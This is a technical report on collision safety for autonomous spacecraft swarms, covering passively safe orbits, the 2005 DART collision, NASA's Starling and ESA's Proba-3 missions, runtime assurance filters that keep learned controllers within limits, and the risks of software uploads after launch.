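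| Simulated transfer | Time covered after loss of control | Delta-v without passive safety | Delta-v with passive safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two craft, low Earth orbit (Guffanti and D'Amico) | 3.2 hours | 253 mm/s | 270 mm/s |
| Three craft, long elliptical Earth orbit (Guffanti and D'Amico) | 10.7 hours | 270 mm/s | 275 mm/s |
| Two craft near the Moon, drift calculated (Takubo and colleagues) | 6.6 days | 5.16 mm/s | 5.22 mm/s |
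| Two craft near the Moon, tube method (Takubo and colleagues) | 6.6 days | 5.16 mm/s | 8.51 mm/s |

The tube method needs 65 percent more delta-v than an unprotected transfer, but that is still less than a centimetre per second. Propellant is therefore a poor reason to leave passive safety out of these transfers. The accuracy of the model is a bigger worry. Takubo and colleagues tested a five-craft swarm 100 times with more realistic gravity. Craft that followed their stored burns without replanning missed their targets by 368 metres to 2.2 kilometres on average. Replanning twice along the way reduced the misses to between 56 and 199 metres, so a swarm near the Moon still needs working software to reach its safe orbits. Even these tests assumed that each craft knew its position perfectly.

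*Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) deals with model errors by adding margin. If a check with more exact equations shows that a drifting craft would come too close, the method assumes larger thruster errors and plans again. This keeps the craft further apart, which is a drawback if the mission needs them close together.

### When a thruster fires in the wrong direction

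All these guarantees apply to craft that stop manoeuvring. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) also requires a craft to drift safely if a burn delivers only part of its planned size, from 0 to 100%. This requirement does not cover burns that run past their planned end or point the wrong way.

A small burn can remove the separation between the orbits. In the example with swings of 300 and 200 metres, if the craft are 575 kilometres above Earth, a burn of 8 centimetres per second along the track at the worst point in the orbit changes a craft's height on the opposite side by 300 metres. That removes the radial gap where the cross-track gap is zero. The two paths now cross, and whether the craft collide depends on when each one reaches the crossing. A 1-newton thruster stuck open on a 100-kilogram craft would produce this change in speed in eight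 seconds.

The margin is far smaller around an asteroid, for the same reason that station-keeping there takes so little propellant. In Lippe and D'Amico's three-craft swarm, a burn of about 1.4 millimetres per second could cancel the 230-metre radial swing between a craft and the one at the centre. The simulated thruster produces only 50 millionths of a newton, but it could complete that burn in less than two and a half minutes. The propulsion system it represents can supply up to 36 metres per second in total.

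The burn needed to cause a collision grows only in proportion to the separation between craft. At ten times the separation in the Earth example, it is 80 centimetres per second, which many spacecraft can easily supply. An attacker who controls one of the craft could also choose the worst moment to fire and make further burns to correct the timing.

In a swarm of nine, one misdirected craft endangers the eight pairs it belongs to, while the other 28 pairs stay safely separated as long as they hold their orbits. If the other craft move to dodge the misdirected one, they lose that guarantee too, unless their planned escape routes are also passively safe.

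## What happened when spacecraft planned their own manoeuvres?

Orbits can keep silent craft apart, but they cannot protect a craft from a neighbour whose software steers towards it. This happened in April 2005 with NASA's DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology). A later NASA probe with the same name hit an asteroid on purpose. The 2005 craft was meant to fly up to MUBLCOM, a communications satellite in orbit since 1999, manoeuvre near it and leave, all within 24 hours and without human help. It could not receive commands, which its designers thought appropriate for a test of autonomy. Export controls kept the full investigation report secret, so the best public account is NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

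### How DART hit its target

For the first eight hours DART flew as planned, apart from some odd navigation readings. Then, as it approached its target, controllers saw it using far more propellant than expected but could not intervene.

The fault was in DART's navigation software, which kept a running estimate of position and speed and compared it with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver. But that receiver's velocity reading was always off by about 0.6 metres per second, which, if uncorrected, produces a position error of 108 metres after three minutes. Each new estimate therefore drifted away from the measurements, and the software restarted from the same bad reading about every three minutes. The thrusters kept firing to correct a course that the software had miscalculated.

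The receiver's error was a known bug, but the DART team had never installed the fix. Most of the team believed the software ignored this velocity reading, and their simulator modelled the reading as perfect. Shortly before launch, engineers also made the software rely more on its own estimate, without testing the change properly, to keep the launch date. The investigators found the old setting would have stopped the cycle. "There was not one single cause," Scott Croomes, who led the investigation, told reporters, according to *A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says*.

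DART approached from behind in MUBLCOM's own orbit, so only the gap along the track kept them apart. For the last 200 metres, it needed a laser sensor to measure that gap. The software would start using the sensor's distance readings only if DART passed through an imaginary sphere of 6.3 metres radius, centred 200 metres behind the target. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so the software did not use the readings. The sensor still supplied the target's direction, and DART steered straight at MUBLCOM without an accurate distance. They collided at 1.5 metres per second, while DART's software calculated that MUBLCOM was 130 metres away and that DART was backing off.

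DART's collision-avoidance software activated 83 seconds before the impact. At 1.5 metres per second, the spacecraft would travel about 125 metres in that time. But the avoidance software used the same navigation data as the guidance software, so it could not choose an effective response.

DART left 3 minutes and 49 seconds after the collision because its software calculated that propellant was running low. The software had overestimated consumption, and about 30 percent of the propellant was still in the tank. A tighter propellant limit might have made DART leave before the collision, but only by luck, because the limit did not depend on the distance to MUBLCOM.

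MUBLCOM survived the impact, which pushed it into a higher orbit, and it restarted itself and resumed operating. DART met none of its 14 requirements for flying close to the target. NASA's investigators recommended that similar spacecraft carry a collision sensor that is completely independent of the main navigation sensors. They also criticised the team's failure analysis because it covered navigation parts that stopped working but not parts that worked badly.

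### How people moved Starling into place

NASA was more cautious with Starling, a group of four CubeSats (small satellites built to a standard size) that it launched in July 2023. Each is about as big as two stacked cereal boxes, and they fly about 575 kilometres above Earth.

Controllers had planned to move all four satellites into a line, one behind another, but the propellant leak left Starling-1 unable to manoeuvre, as Miller and colleagues describe. The other three had to close a gap of more than 3,000 kilometres to reach it, and their first attempts failed because of various other faults. By mid-November 2023 the four were in single file. For nearly four months, weekly burns by the three working craft kept the satellites 60 to 100 kilometres apart. In early March 2024 the same three craft fired their thrusters again to enter passively safe orbits. The burns produced less separation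 than the team had planned, but it was enough for the experiments and nobody corrected it.

Engineers on the ground planned all of these moves. In an experiment called ROMEO (Reconfiguration and Orbit Maintenance Experiments Onboard), software on the satellites was supposed to take over some of this work.

### What ROMEO's limits caught

Each ROMEO trial fitted into 48 hours. The software worked out a plan an hour before the first ground contact of the day, and the satellite sent it down on the next pass. People on the ground checked whether the planned path came too close to any other object. If they approved the plan, they sent up the commands that let the software carry it out 24 hours after making it. Each plan could use at most 0.6 metres per second of delta-v in total and 0.292 metres per second in any single burn.

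In December 2023 and January 2024 the software could not keep a steady estimate of the spacecraft's orbit. Its first plan, produced on 1 February, required a total velocity change of 4.56 metres per second, nearly eight times the limit. Later attempts reduced the total to about 1.20 metres per second, still twice the limit, and the individual burns were also too large. In March the software stopped producing plans.

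While looking for the reason, the team found a mistake in the navigation filter, the program that estimates the orbit from GPS readings. The filter converted wrongly between a reference frame that turns with Earth and one that stays fixed against the stars. Its estimates of the orbit's size and shape agreed closely with the ground team's, but its estimates of the orbit's tilt and orientation were wrong by an amount that rose and fell over 300 days. Miller and colleagues do not say how much this error contributed to the oversized plans. The team tried to correct the error but failed, so it switched to the position and velocity that the GPS receiver itself calculates.

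After the switch, ROMEO produced plans that met every requirement. The team then rehearsed carrying them out, with the experiment's computer blocked from commanding the rest of the spacecraft. The software sent its commands at the wrong time, but no thruster fired because of the block.

The delta-v limits worked well against the oversized plans. If a plan needs eight times the expected propellant, something is probably wrong, and a limit can stop the plan before anyone knows the cause. But the plans that passed every check were ones the software would have carried out at the wrong time. The ground screening could not have caught this either, because it examined the planned path, not the path a mistimed burn would produce.

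A single burn within the limits could also have endangered a neighbour. At Starling's altitude, a burn of 0.292 metres per second along the track changes the orbit's average altitude by about 540 metres, so the craft gains or loses about 75 kilometres a day relative to the others. When the satellites were in single file, one such burn in the wrong direction could have closed the gap to a neighbour in about a day. In the passively safe formation, a burn meant to widen the radial swing by 540 metres would narrow it by the same amount if it came 48 minutes (half an orbit) late.

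ROMEO's limits were conditions that a plan had to meet, not physical safeguards such as circuits that could cut off a thruster. The reference-frame error also shows how much the experiment depended on people. The team could confirm the error by comparing the filter's output with the ground team's own, more precise estimate of the orbit, a check that a swarm with only its own estimate could not make.

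### Has Starling flown its own plan?

NASA's accounts differ on how far ROMEO succeeded. In 2024, Miller and colleagues reported that it did not meet its full success criteria and that the satellites could not execute its plans. They counted full success on three of Starling's five objectives and minimum success on the other two. *Swarming for Success*, NASA's public article about the end of the main mission, says the swarm completed "all key mission objectives", but later says the ROMEO team was still working to reduce propellant use and demonstrate the manoeuvres. Benz calls ROMEO a partial demonstration in *Starling CubeSat Swarm*, a set of slides on the mission's lessons. According to the slides, timing problems had prevented autonomous manoeuvres and the software had not yet made a plan for the whole swarm.

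However, a web page that NASA revised in March 2026 lists ROMEO under the first phase of the mission and states that the experiment "demonstrated execution" of manoeuvres to maintain the swarm. The team may have succeeded later, during the mission's extension, and NASA may have listed that success under the wrong phase. But the page gives no date, burn size or orbit measurement, and its next sentence claims success only in estimating the orbit and planning a change. The 2024 paper is more detailed, so it is better evidence for the main mission.

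In a later and clearer case, Starling planned and carried out a manoeuvre by itself to avoid a Starlink satellite. The test used a screening service that NASA built during the extension with SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites also avoid collisions automatically. Operators submit their planned paths to the service, which warns them of close approaches. One operator can then accept responsibility for moving, as Starling did in the test.

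That is real progress since 2024, because the spacecraft fired a thruster according to a plan made on board. However, the close approach was simulated, so a bad burn would not have caused the collision being tested. The test also relied on a ground service to detect the threat and decide which spacecraft should move. Avoiding one satellite is easier than moving several craft that must all avoid one another, and Benz lists coordinated swarm manoeuvres among the remaining gaps.

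The Starling team had already dealt with a real risk from Starlink more simply, by raising the orbit. SpaceX warned before the mission that the planned orbit might bring the satellites close to Starlink craft, so Starling flies about 10 kilometres higher than first intended (Howell, 2026, *NASA satellites ace world's 1st 'lost-in-space' GPS-free navigation experiment*).

### Talking, agreeing and finding one another

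A swarm that plans its own manoeuvres needs a working network, a shared plan and accurate knowledge of where each spacecraft is. Starling tested each of these separately.

The satellites always found one another over the radio network within the five-minute goal, and in less than a minute if the team forced traffic through it. The network's overall reliability was typically well above 90 percent, but files larger than about 50 kilobytes often failed to arrive intact. Starling-1's own ground radio was faulty, and the problem with large files meant the team could not use the network to send it the software it needed for the next experiment. Only three satellites took part in that experiment.

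In that experiment, Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy, the satellites measured the upper atmosphere using GPS signals and had to agree on which signals each would track. Each craft shared its data with the others and calculated a plan for the group. Miller and colleagues counted the swarm as in agreement when all three had the same plan. In one test period they agreed in 893 of 2,709 one-second steps, about a third of the time. Disagreements lasted 2 seconds on average and 46 seconds at worst, far below the goal of 5 minutes.

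This is an excellent result for choosing GPS signals, since a few seconds of disagreement lose only a little data. But if two craft fire their thrusters while their plans disagree, each may move into space the other is planning to occupy, and agreeing again two seconds later does not undo the burns. A swarm could wait until its plans have matched for some time before firing, but that would delay its response in an emergency.

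The third experiment, StarFOX, used star trackers, the small cameras that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. These cameras can also photograph other satellites as points of light. One picture gives the direction to a neighbour but not its distance, so the software has to combine many pictures taken as the craft move. In one test, with a neighbour about 80 kilometres away, the first estimate of the distance was wrong by about 2 kilometres. After further pictures, the uncertainty was about 1 percent of the distance, or 800 metres. That is good enough at 80 kilometres, but craft that pass within 200 metres of each other could not rely on this method unless the uncertainty stayed near 1 percent of the distance at short range.

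The hardest version of StarFOX finds the orbits of the whole swarm without GPS, which makes it the most useful version far from Earth. Hardware problems stopped both attempts to do this in orbit in May 2024, although the 2026 web page credits Starling with the ability. The team later ran the flight software on the ground, using about 3,300 real pictures from the satellites and a simulated radio link between the satellites. After 36 hours, the uncertainty in one craft's position had fallen from 3–6 kilometres, depending on the direction, to 1–2 kilometres.

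In 2026, Starling ran an experiment called FALCON. A satellite photographed other objects in orbit, matched them to an onboard catalogue of about 20,000 objects, and used them as landmarks to work out its own orbit. Over three days, without help from operators, FALCON also improved the predicted paths of 200 of those objects. FALCON does not plan or carry out burns, but it helps with the problem that held ROMEO back, which was knowing the orbit well enough to plan one. Howell reports that NASA has extended the Starling mission to at least 2028.

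### Proba-3 and a month of silence

Proba-3, a pair of European spacecraft launched in December 2024, has the best record of close flying. The Occulter carries a disc 1.4 metres wide that blocks the Sun, and the Coronagraph stays in the disc's shadow to photograph the Sun's faint outer atmosphere. The shadow is 8 centimetres wide and the opening of the Coronagraph's telescope is 5 centimetres wide, which leaves 1.5 centimetres on each side. The craft must therefore hold their positions to about a millimetre while flying 150 metres apart, according to ESA's *Proba-3 Frequently Asked Questions*.

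The two spacecraft hold formation for up to six hours at a time near the top of a long orbit, more than 60,000 kilometres from Earth, where gravity is weaker and holding formation takes less propellant. OKDiario's *Europa ya puede crear eclipses solares de hasta seis horas sin esperar* lists the sensors: star trackers, GPS, a radio link, cameras that follow patterns of lights on the other craft, and a laser that gives the most precise distance measurement. The craft make corrections themselves, without continuous commands from the ground.

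By early March 2026, the two Proba-3 spacecraft had completed more than 60 orbits with formation flying, according to ESA's *Work ongoing to restore contact with Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026). This is much stronger evidence than a single demonstration, because it shows that onboard software can repeatedly control two healthy craft at close range.

The Coronagraph then failed in a different way. On the weekend of 14 February 2026, a fault set off a chain reaction that made the craft gradually lose control of its orientation and prevented it from entering safe mode. Its solar panel turned away from the Sun, the battery ran down and the radio stopped transmitting. Fanpage.it's *L’ESA ristabilisce i contatti con il satellite perso da un mese* reports that the mission team's first analysis pointed to a rare combination of events during a routine manoeuvre. A semaphore, a software flag that lets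 programs take turns using a shared resource, had become stuck, which can leave a program waiting for it indefinitely.

The two craft were about 4 kilometres apart, out of formation, when the Coronagraph began to drift away, according to ESA's *Where is Proba-3's Coronagraph* (2026). Had they been in formation, 150 metres apart, even a drift of 1 centimetre per second towards the Occulter would have closed the gap in about four hours, although the healthy Occulter could have tried to move away.

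ESA searched for the lost craft with telescopes and a powerful radar on the ground. The Coronagraph's brightness rose and fell in a regular pattern, which showed that it was spinning slowly. Controllers then tried to send commands when the solar panel would face the Sun and might briefly power the receiver. A ground station in Spain picked up a signal on 18 March, according to Redwire, the company that supplied the onboard computer. The propellant tank was half frozen and had to warm up before the thrusters could work. The craft had been silent for 32 days, or about 39 orbits, while the simulated passively safe transfers allowed for only one or two orbits.

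Both craft then received new programs. ESA's *We're back* reports that the team patched the root cause and then safely repeated the operation that had triggered the failure. Formation flying resumed in early June, and pictures from 4 June showed that the telescope was undamaged, according to ESA (2026). By August the pair had produced their 62nd artificial eclipse of routine operations, OKDiario reports, a count that evidently excludes some eclipses included in the March figure.

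ESA chose an orbit from which both craft will fall back into the atmosphere without further burns, within about four years of the failure, so neither can become lasting debris. This protection would have worked even if the Coronagraph had never recovered.

### Flying near Earth is an easier test

Signals from Earth took at most a fifth of a second to reach the three missions, and each mission relied on help that a swarm at Mars would not have.

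| Test | What people on the ground could do | Help that is missing at Mars |
|---|---|---|
| DART | Watch, but not send commands | GPS |
| Starling, ROMEO | Approve or reject each plan, with daily contact | GPS, independent tracking of every craft |
| Starling, FALCON | Supply the catalogue of known objects | Thousands of catalogued satellites to use as landmarks |
| Proba-3 | Command both craft and patch their software | GPS in the low part of each orbit, telescopes and radar that can find a silent craft |

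DART came closest to deep-space conditions, because nobody could intervene, and it failed within 11 hours. Proba-3 is a partial exception to the dependence on GPS. It holds its formation far above the navigation satellites, where it must use its own sensors to measure the distance between the craft. But it gets a new GPS position each time it comes back down, about every 20 hours.

Some of Starling's methods could still work at Mars. ROMEO waited 24 hours between planning a burn and carrying it out, far longer than a signal needs to reach Mars and return, so people could approve routine burns for a swarm there whenever they had contact. They could not approve an urgent burn in time to avoid a collision, and no test on Starling or Proba-3 has shown a swarm choosing such a burn without outside help.

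Spacecraft in deep space carry out long burns alone, but people on Earth usually plan them in advance, and software can still interrupt them. *Distant Spacecraft Near Mercury Hit by Outage Like All Those Banks* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a software fault cut short the burn that put the European-Japanese probe BepiColombo into orbit around Mercury. Controllers discovered this only after a scheduled loss of contact, when they found that the probe was in safe mode and had achieved about 77 percent of the planned change in velocity.

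The number of craft and the distance between them also matter. Starling had four satellites, but they flew tens of kilometres apart. Proba-3's craft flew 150 metres apart, but there were only two of them, so neither could hit a third while avoiding the other.

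## Can a simple checker keep a complex or learned controller within limits?

Starling's limits on delta-v stopped ROMEO's oversized plans before anyone knew what was wrong with the software. Runtime assurance applies the same idea to every command while a spacecraft is moving. Engineers put a checker between the actuators and the controller, the program that chooses each command. The checker passes any command that keeps the craft within set limits and changes or replaces the rest.

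Engineers have to verify only the checker, which can be small, so the controller can be something too complicated to verify, such as a neural network that learned to steer by trial and error in simulation. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to verify a network directly. Researchers proved that it would always dock a simulated spacecraft and never hit the target too fast, but only for simple motion in two dimensions. The paper also calls safe mode a rudimentary form of runtime assurance. Safe mode protects the craft by interrupting the mission, whereas newer checkers try to correct the command and let the mission continue.

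### Switching and filtering

In a switching design, also known as Simplex, the craft carries a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. The checker predicts where each command from the main controller would take the craft. If the predicted path stays within the limits, the command goes through. Otherwise the backup takes over, which it must do while it can still keep the craft safe.

A simple switch of this kind has worked inside the International Space Station. On 27 May 2025 a neural network controlled an Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies around the station using fans. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that the robot's first attempt to dock failed. When the robot strayed too far from its intended position, its error detection switched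 to the standard controller, which held it in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

The team could not determine the cause, but suspects that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. If so, the backup was using the same estimate. That did no harm to a robot hovering in a cabin, but it could be dangerous near another spacecraft.

A filtering design has no separate backup. At every step, the checker solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe command closest to the one the controller asked for:

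minimise ‖u − u_desired‖², subject to every safety condition and the thrusters' limits

Here u_desired is the thrust the controller requested in each of three directions, and u is the thrust the craft will use. If a requested burn points partly towards a neighbour and partly sideways, the filter can remove the dangerous part and keep the rest.

A filter can enforce many limits at once, while a switch usually handles one or a few and may intervene earlier than necessary, according to Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. But a filter needs access to low-level commands such as thrust. If the controller produces only waypoints (places to go or directions to face), a checker working on those waypoints cannot directly limit speed or turning force.

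Switches can also be easier to verify. In *Verifiable Control and Calibrated Trust in Embodied Neuromorphic Agents for Safety-Critical Applications*, Kaczmarek describes a lunar rover switch with five states and 12 transitions, few enough to check exhaustively. It stops the rover if, for example, a collision is less than two seconds away. Kaczmarek tested the system on real processors but did not fly it. Two seconds may be enough for a slow rover, but a spacecraft with a weak thruster needs much longer to stop.

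### Braking in time

Suppose a 10-kilogram craft with a 0.1-newton thruster is approaching a forbidden zone around its neighbour at 0.5 metres per second. The thruster can slow it by 0.01 metres per second every second, so it needs 50 seconds and 12.5 metres to stop. At 10 metres from the zone, the craft has not yet broken any rule, but if the checker starts full braking only then, the craft will still enter the zone at 22 centimetres per second.

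The checker's definition of safety therefore has to include the ability to stop. Engineers express this with a control barrier function, h, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For the approaching craft, a suitable function is

h = √(2as) − v

where s is the distance left before the forbidden zone, a is the deceleration the thruster can provide and v is the closing speed. The square root is the highest speed from which the craft can stop in time, so h is its speed margin.

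The filter limits how quickly this margin may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that the designers choose. The condition lets the margin h fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it reaches zero, so a craft that starts safe stays safe. In this example, as long as h is not negative, the condition never requires more braking than the thruster can supply.

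The table shows what the filter would require if γ were 0.02 per second and the craft were moving at 0.5 metres per second.

| Distance left | Highest safe speed | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.00 m/s | None |
| 20 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.053 N |
| 12.5 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.1 N, the thruster's maximum |
| 10 m | 0.45 m/s | More than the thruster can supply |

If the controller commands the craft to coast at 20 metres, the filter changes the command to 0.053 newtons of braking. If the controller is already braking harder than that, the filter changes nothing. With these numbers, the filter starts intervening about 33 metres from the zone. A larger γ would let the craft keep its speed for longer and then brake harder.

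Orbital motion can also push the craft towards its neighbour. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs allow for this in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (2023) by subtracting the strongest such push from the thruster's braking power. The limits in their study let a craft be up to a kilometre from its target and move at up to 1 metre per second in each direction. Under those limits, the example craft could count on less than half its braking power, so its stopping distance would increase from 12.5 to about 26 metres.

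### Five satellites inspecting a sixth

Dunlap and colleagues simulated five 12-kilogram satellites inspecting a sixth, which did not manoeuvre, in low Earth orbit. Their filter had to enforce several rules at the same time:

- Every pair of satellites must stay at least 10 metres apart.
- An inspector must slow down as it approaches the target, to about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.
- It must stay within 1 kilometre of the target and below 1 metre per second in each direction.
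- Its camera must not point near the Sun, either when it faces the target or if it were to turn towards another inspector.
- If the thrusters stop working, the satellites must drift for at least 500 seconds without colliding.

Dunlap and colleagues first tested the filter with a controller designed to break these rules. The controller commanded all five inspectors to fly at the target for 1,000 seconds, then to fly beyond the 1-kilometre boundary for 2,000 seconds. The filter enforced every rule, both as a single central filter that had the positions and commands of all five inspectors and as five separate filters that had the other inspectors' positions but not their commands.

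The team then ran a Monte Carlo test, with a 500-second simulation from each of 2,000 random starting points that broke no rule. The central filter never failed, while the separate filters failed in 181 runs, or about 9 percent.

All 181 failures involved the rule about turning the camera towards another inspector. Each filter assumed its satellite could brake at full power to obey this rule. Sometimes a satellite had to obey a conflicting rule at the same moment and could not brake that hard, but the other filters could not detect this. The central filter could adjust all the satellites together. When the team removed the camera rule, the separate filters also passed all 2,000 runs.

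The central filter had no failures in 2,000 runs, so its true failure rate from such starting points is probably below 0.15 percent. But the main controller sent no commands during these runs, and only the handful of individual simulations tested the filter against a bad controller. The runs therefore show that the filter could handle many starting positions, but not that it could resist a bad controller from all of them.

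A central filter also needs a reliable radio link to every member of the swarm, and if its computer fails, they all lose their protection. Separate filters avoid this weakness but must make assumptions about their neighbours. To prevent collisions between inspectors, Dunlap and colleagues assume that both will brake. If only one does, it needs twice the distance. The drift rule protects an inspector from a neighbour that goes silent, but only for 500 seconds, about a twelfth of an orbit. It does not protect against a neighbour that keeps firing its thrusters in the wrong direction.

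The filter could not enforce the limit on propellant, because forbidding thrust would also stop the satellite from braking. Dunlap and colleagues instead used a switch to a backup controller. Before a satellite reaches its limit of 20 metres per second of delta-v, the backup steers it into an elliptical path around the target that needs no further thrust in the simplified model. In a simulation with one satellite, the switch worked against a controller designed to use as much propellant as possible.

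### When the rules conflict

If no thrust satisfies all the rules, the filter's optimisation problem has no solution, so designers have to decide in advance which rule the filter should relax. For example, it could relax the rule against pointing a camera at the Sun in order to avoid a collision, because the Sun may ruin the camera but a collision can destroy two spacecraft.

Filters can avoid some conflicts by sharing commands. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) presents filters for a spacecraft that catches a tumbling satellite with a robot arm. Separate filters check the craft's path, its orientation and the arm, and each takes account of the commands that earlier filters have corrected. This worked in simulation. Members of a swarm would have to exchange these commands by radio.

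Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose a checker for every decision made by a satellite's AI software, including when to run a computing task. Six rules cover spare power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation and the AI's confidence in its own output. The checker approves decisions that pass every rule. Depending on how serious a violation is, it either replaces the decision with a safe default and notifies the ground, or blocks it. Glass Box is a simulated design for a single satellite and has not run on spacecraft hardware.

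In the paper's example, a satellite is three minutes from entering Earth's shadow. It generates 4.20 watts and uses 3.70, and its AI tries to run a wildfire detector that needs another 0.52. Running it would leave the satellite 0.02 watts short, but the power rule requires a 0.5-watt surplus. The checker delays the task by six minutes, supposedly until the satellite is back in sunlight.

But six minutes later the satellite would be three minutes into the shadow, where a satellite at that height typically spends about half an hour. The rule also has a more serious flaw, which could make a checker dangerous even if it applied the rule perfectly. It compares power use with what the solar panels are generating, which is nothing in the shadow. Taken literally, it would reject every command there, including a burn to avoid a collision, however full the battery was.

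### What has run on hardware and in orbit

The Air Force Research Laboratory's three-year STARS programme extended the work of Dunlap and colleagues. It combined neural networks with filters and switches, and added limits on temperature, battery charge and communication. STARS did not fly in space. Hobbs and colleagues describe tests in which drones imitated satellite movements. The neural network carried out its task while the filter kept it within the limits. In another test, a person used a joystick to steer a platform carrying a laser, and the checker kept the beam out of a forbidden area.

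The STARS team also ran the software on commercial or radiation-tolerant processors of the kinds that small spacecraft carry. Most versions of the filter finished each calculation in less than 2 of the 100 milliseconds available to the control system. A long mission in deep space might need the most radiation-resistant processors, which are often a decade or more behind ordinary ones.

STARS found that a network trained with a filter in place can come to depend on the filter to get out of risky situations instead of learning to avoid them, and that training should penalise the network whenever the filter has to intervene. Without that penalty, the controller may be less safe than it appears if the filter ever fails.

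Barrier-function filters have also flown on an aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes tests with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on a modified F-16. The filter changed the pilot's commands only when the aircraft approached a limit. This is good evidence that a filter can work on a fast, real vehicle, but a pilot was on board and the filter did not have to account for orbital motion.

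A neural network first successfully controlled a satellite's attitude, the direction it faces, in an orbital test on 30 October 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained the network entirely in simulation and then uploaded it to InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German CubeSat. The network turned the satellite, without changing its path, by changing the speed of spinning wheels inside it. In later tests, an improved network repeatedly brought the satellite to within 1 degree of the requested direction, as measured by the satellite's own gyroscopes.

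InnoCube also carried a software checker, called the Safety Cage, that capped the speed of the wheels and how quickly they could change speed. If the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second, the Safety Cage would switch the network off and leave the satellite idle. This was safe because InnoCube generates enough power even while tumbling. The Safety Cage never had to switch the network off, so the flights showed that the network could work within the limits but did not test the shutdown in an emergency.

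In 2026 Hobbs and colleagues reported another flight, on a CubeSat about twice the size of InnoCube. A neural network chose where the satellite should point, and the ordinary control system turned it. The network had to keep a sensor facing a chosen direction without pointing it within 45 degrees of the Sun. When the Sun came too close, the network correctly turned the sensor away.

The team had run the network through thousands of simple simulations, then ten tests on the flight processor and eight that included the satellite's control electronics. The processor tests revealed an error in the calculation of the pointing commands. The team also fitted a monitor that estimates how well the network is likely to perform. When they applied it to the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall about 350 seconds before the sensor left its intended direction. They left the results of the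 runtime assurance system, which would enforce the limits, for a later paper.

| Work | Where the controller ran | What happened with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Chapin and colleagues | Inside the space station | It switched to the standard controller once |
| Djebko and colleagues | In orbit | It capped the wheels but never had to shut down the network |
| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | In orbit | No results for enforcing limits yet |
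| STARS | Drones, laboratory platforms and spacecraft processors | It kept the controllers within limits in ground tests |
| Glass Box | Simulated design | No hardware results |

None of these flights tested what a swarm needs most, a checker that stops a bad thruster command from causing a collision between spacecraft.

### When the checker has the wrong information

A filter can keep a craft safe only if it has an accurate estimate of the craft's position. When DART hit its target at 1.5 metres per second, its software calculated that the target was 130 metres away. The craft in the braking example could stop within that distance when travelling at 1.6 metres per second, so a filter that used DART's estimate would not have intervened.

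Designers can allow for errors of a known size. If a distance reading is never wrong by more than 5 metres, the filter can subtract 5 metres from every reading. But a fixed margin cannot cover an error that keeps growing, or false positions sent by a compromised neighbour. A checker with its own sensor has a better chance of detecting either problem.

The checker also predicts how the craft will respond to commands, and this prediction can be wrong. On InnoCube, the wheels sometimes did not respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, a delay the simulation had not included. In one set of seven turns, the satellite took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. The network still worked despite the difference, but InnoCube was only turning on the spot. With a 20-second thruster delay, the craft in the braking example would travel 10 metres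 before it began to slow, and would need 22.5 metres to stop instead of 12.5. If the thruster were also 20 percent weaker than expected, the craft would need almost 26 metres.

The STARS researchers developed a version of the filter that accounts for disturbances up to a known size. The drawback is that the craft has to brake earlier and stay further away, even when nothing is wrong.

A filter can also disturb a controller that works well on its own. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) gives an aircraft example in which a filter kept the motion within limits but, while active, significantly changed how the whole control system behaved. Engineers therefore have to test the controller and the filter together.

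### When the checker shares a computer with the controller

Clementine's time limit on thruster firing failed because it ran on the same computer as the software it was meant to restrain. Many runtime assurance systems could fail the same way. InnoCube's Safety Cage was a separate program but part of the same attitude-control software as the neural network. If the processor had frozen, both would have stopped.

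A shared processor can also leave the filter too little time. In the STARS tests, the filter took longer to calculate when the controller's commands were unsafe, which is when the craft needs it most. The longest time measured for each version in those tests is not a proven upper limit. A faulty controller that uses too much of the processor's time could delay the filter further.

An attacker is harder to guard against. Kaczmarek tested his system against attacks on its sensor processing but assumed that the attacker could not reach the checker. On a spacecraft that accepts new software by radio, an attacker who can replace the controller may be able to replace the checker too, or change its limits. The STARS interface lets operators adjust the limits and turn individual rules off, which is useful during a mission but gives an intruder another way to weaken the checker. A checker built as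 a separate circuit, with settings that the main computer cannot change, would remain in place even if an attacker controlled all the flight software.

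## Who should be able to change the swarm's software after launch?

If nobody can change a checker after launch, attackers cannot weaken it, but engineers cannot fix it either. The same trade-off applies to all the software on a distant spacecraft. Controllers have rescued some missions by sending new code, but they have also ended missions by sending a few wrong numbers.

### Three Mars missions lost after an upload

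By January 1982, three of the four batteries on NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been on Mars since 1976, were losing capacity. Battery experts recommended a new charging routine. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that controllers sent it on 19 November 1982 and that the lander's next transmission never arrived.

The new routine had overwritten the pointing angles for the lander's main antenna, though controllers first suspected the batteries. One of the two receivers had already failed and the other was permanently connected to that antenna, so the mistake disrupted the link in both directions. Engineers spent months trying to get a correction through, transmitting at 80 kilowatts.

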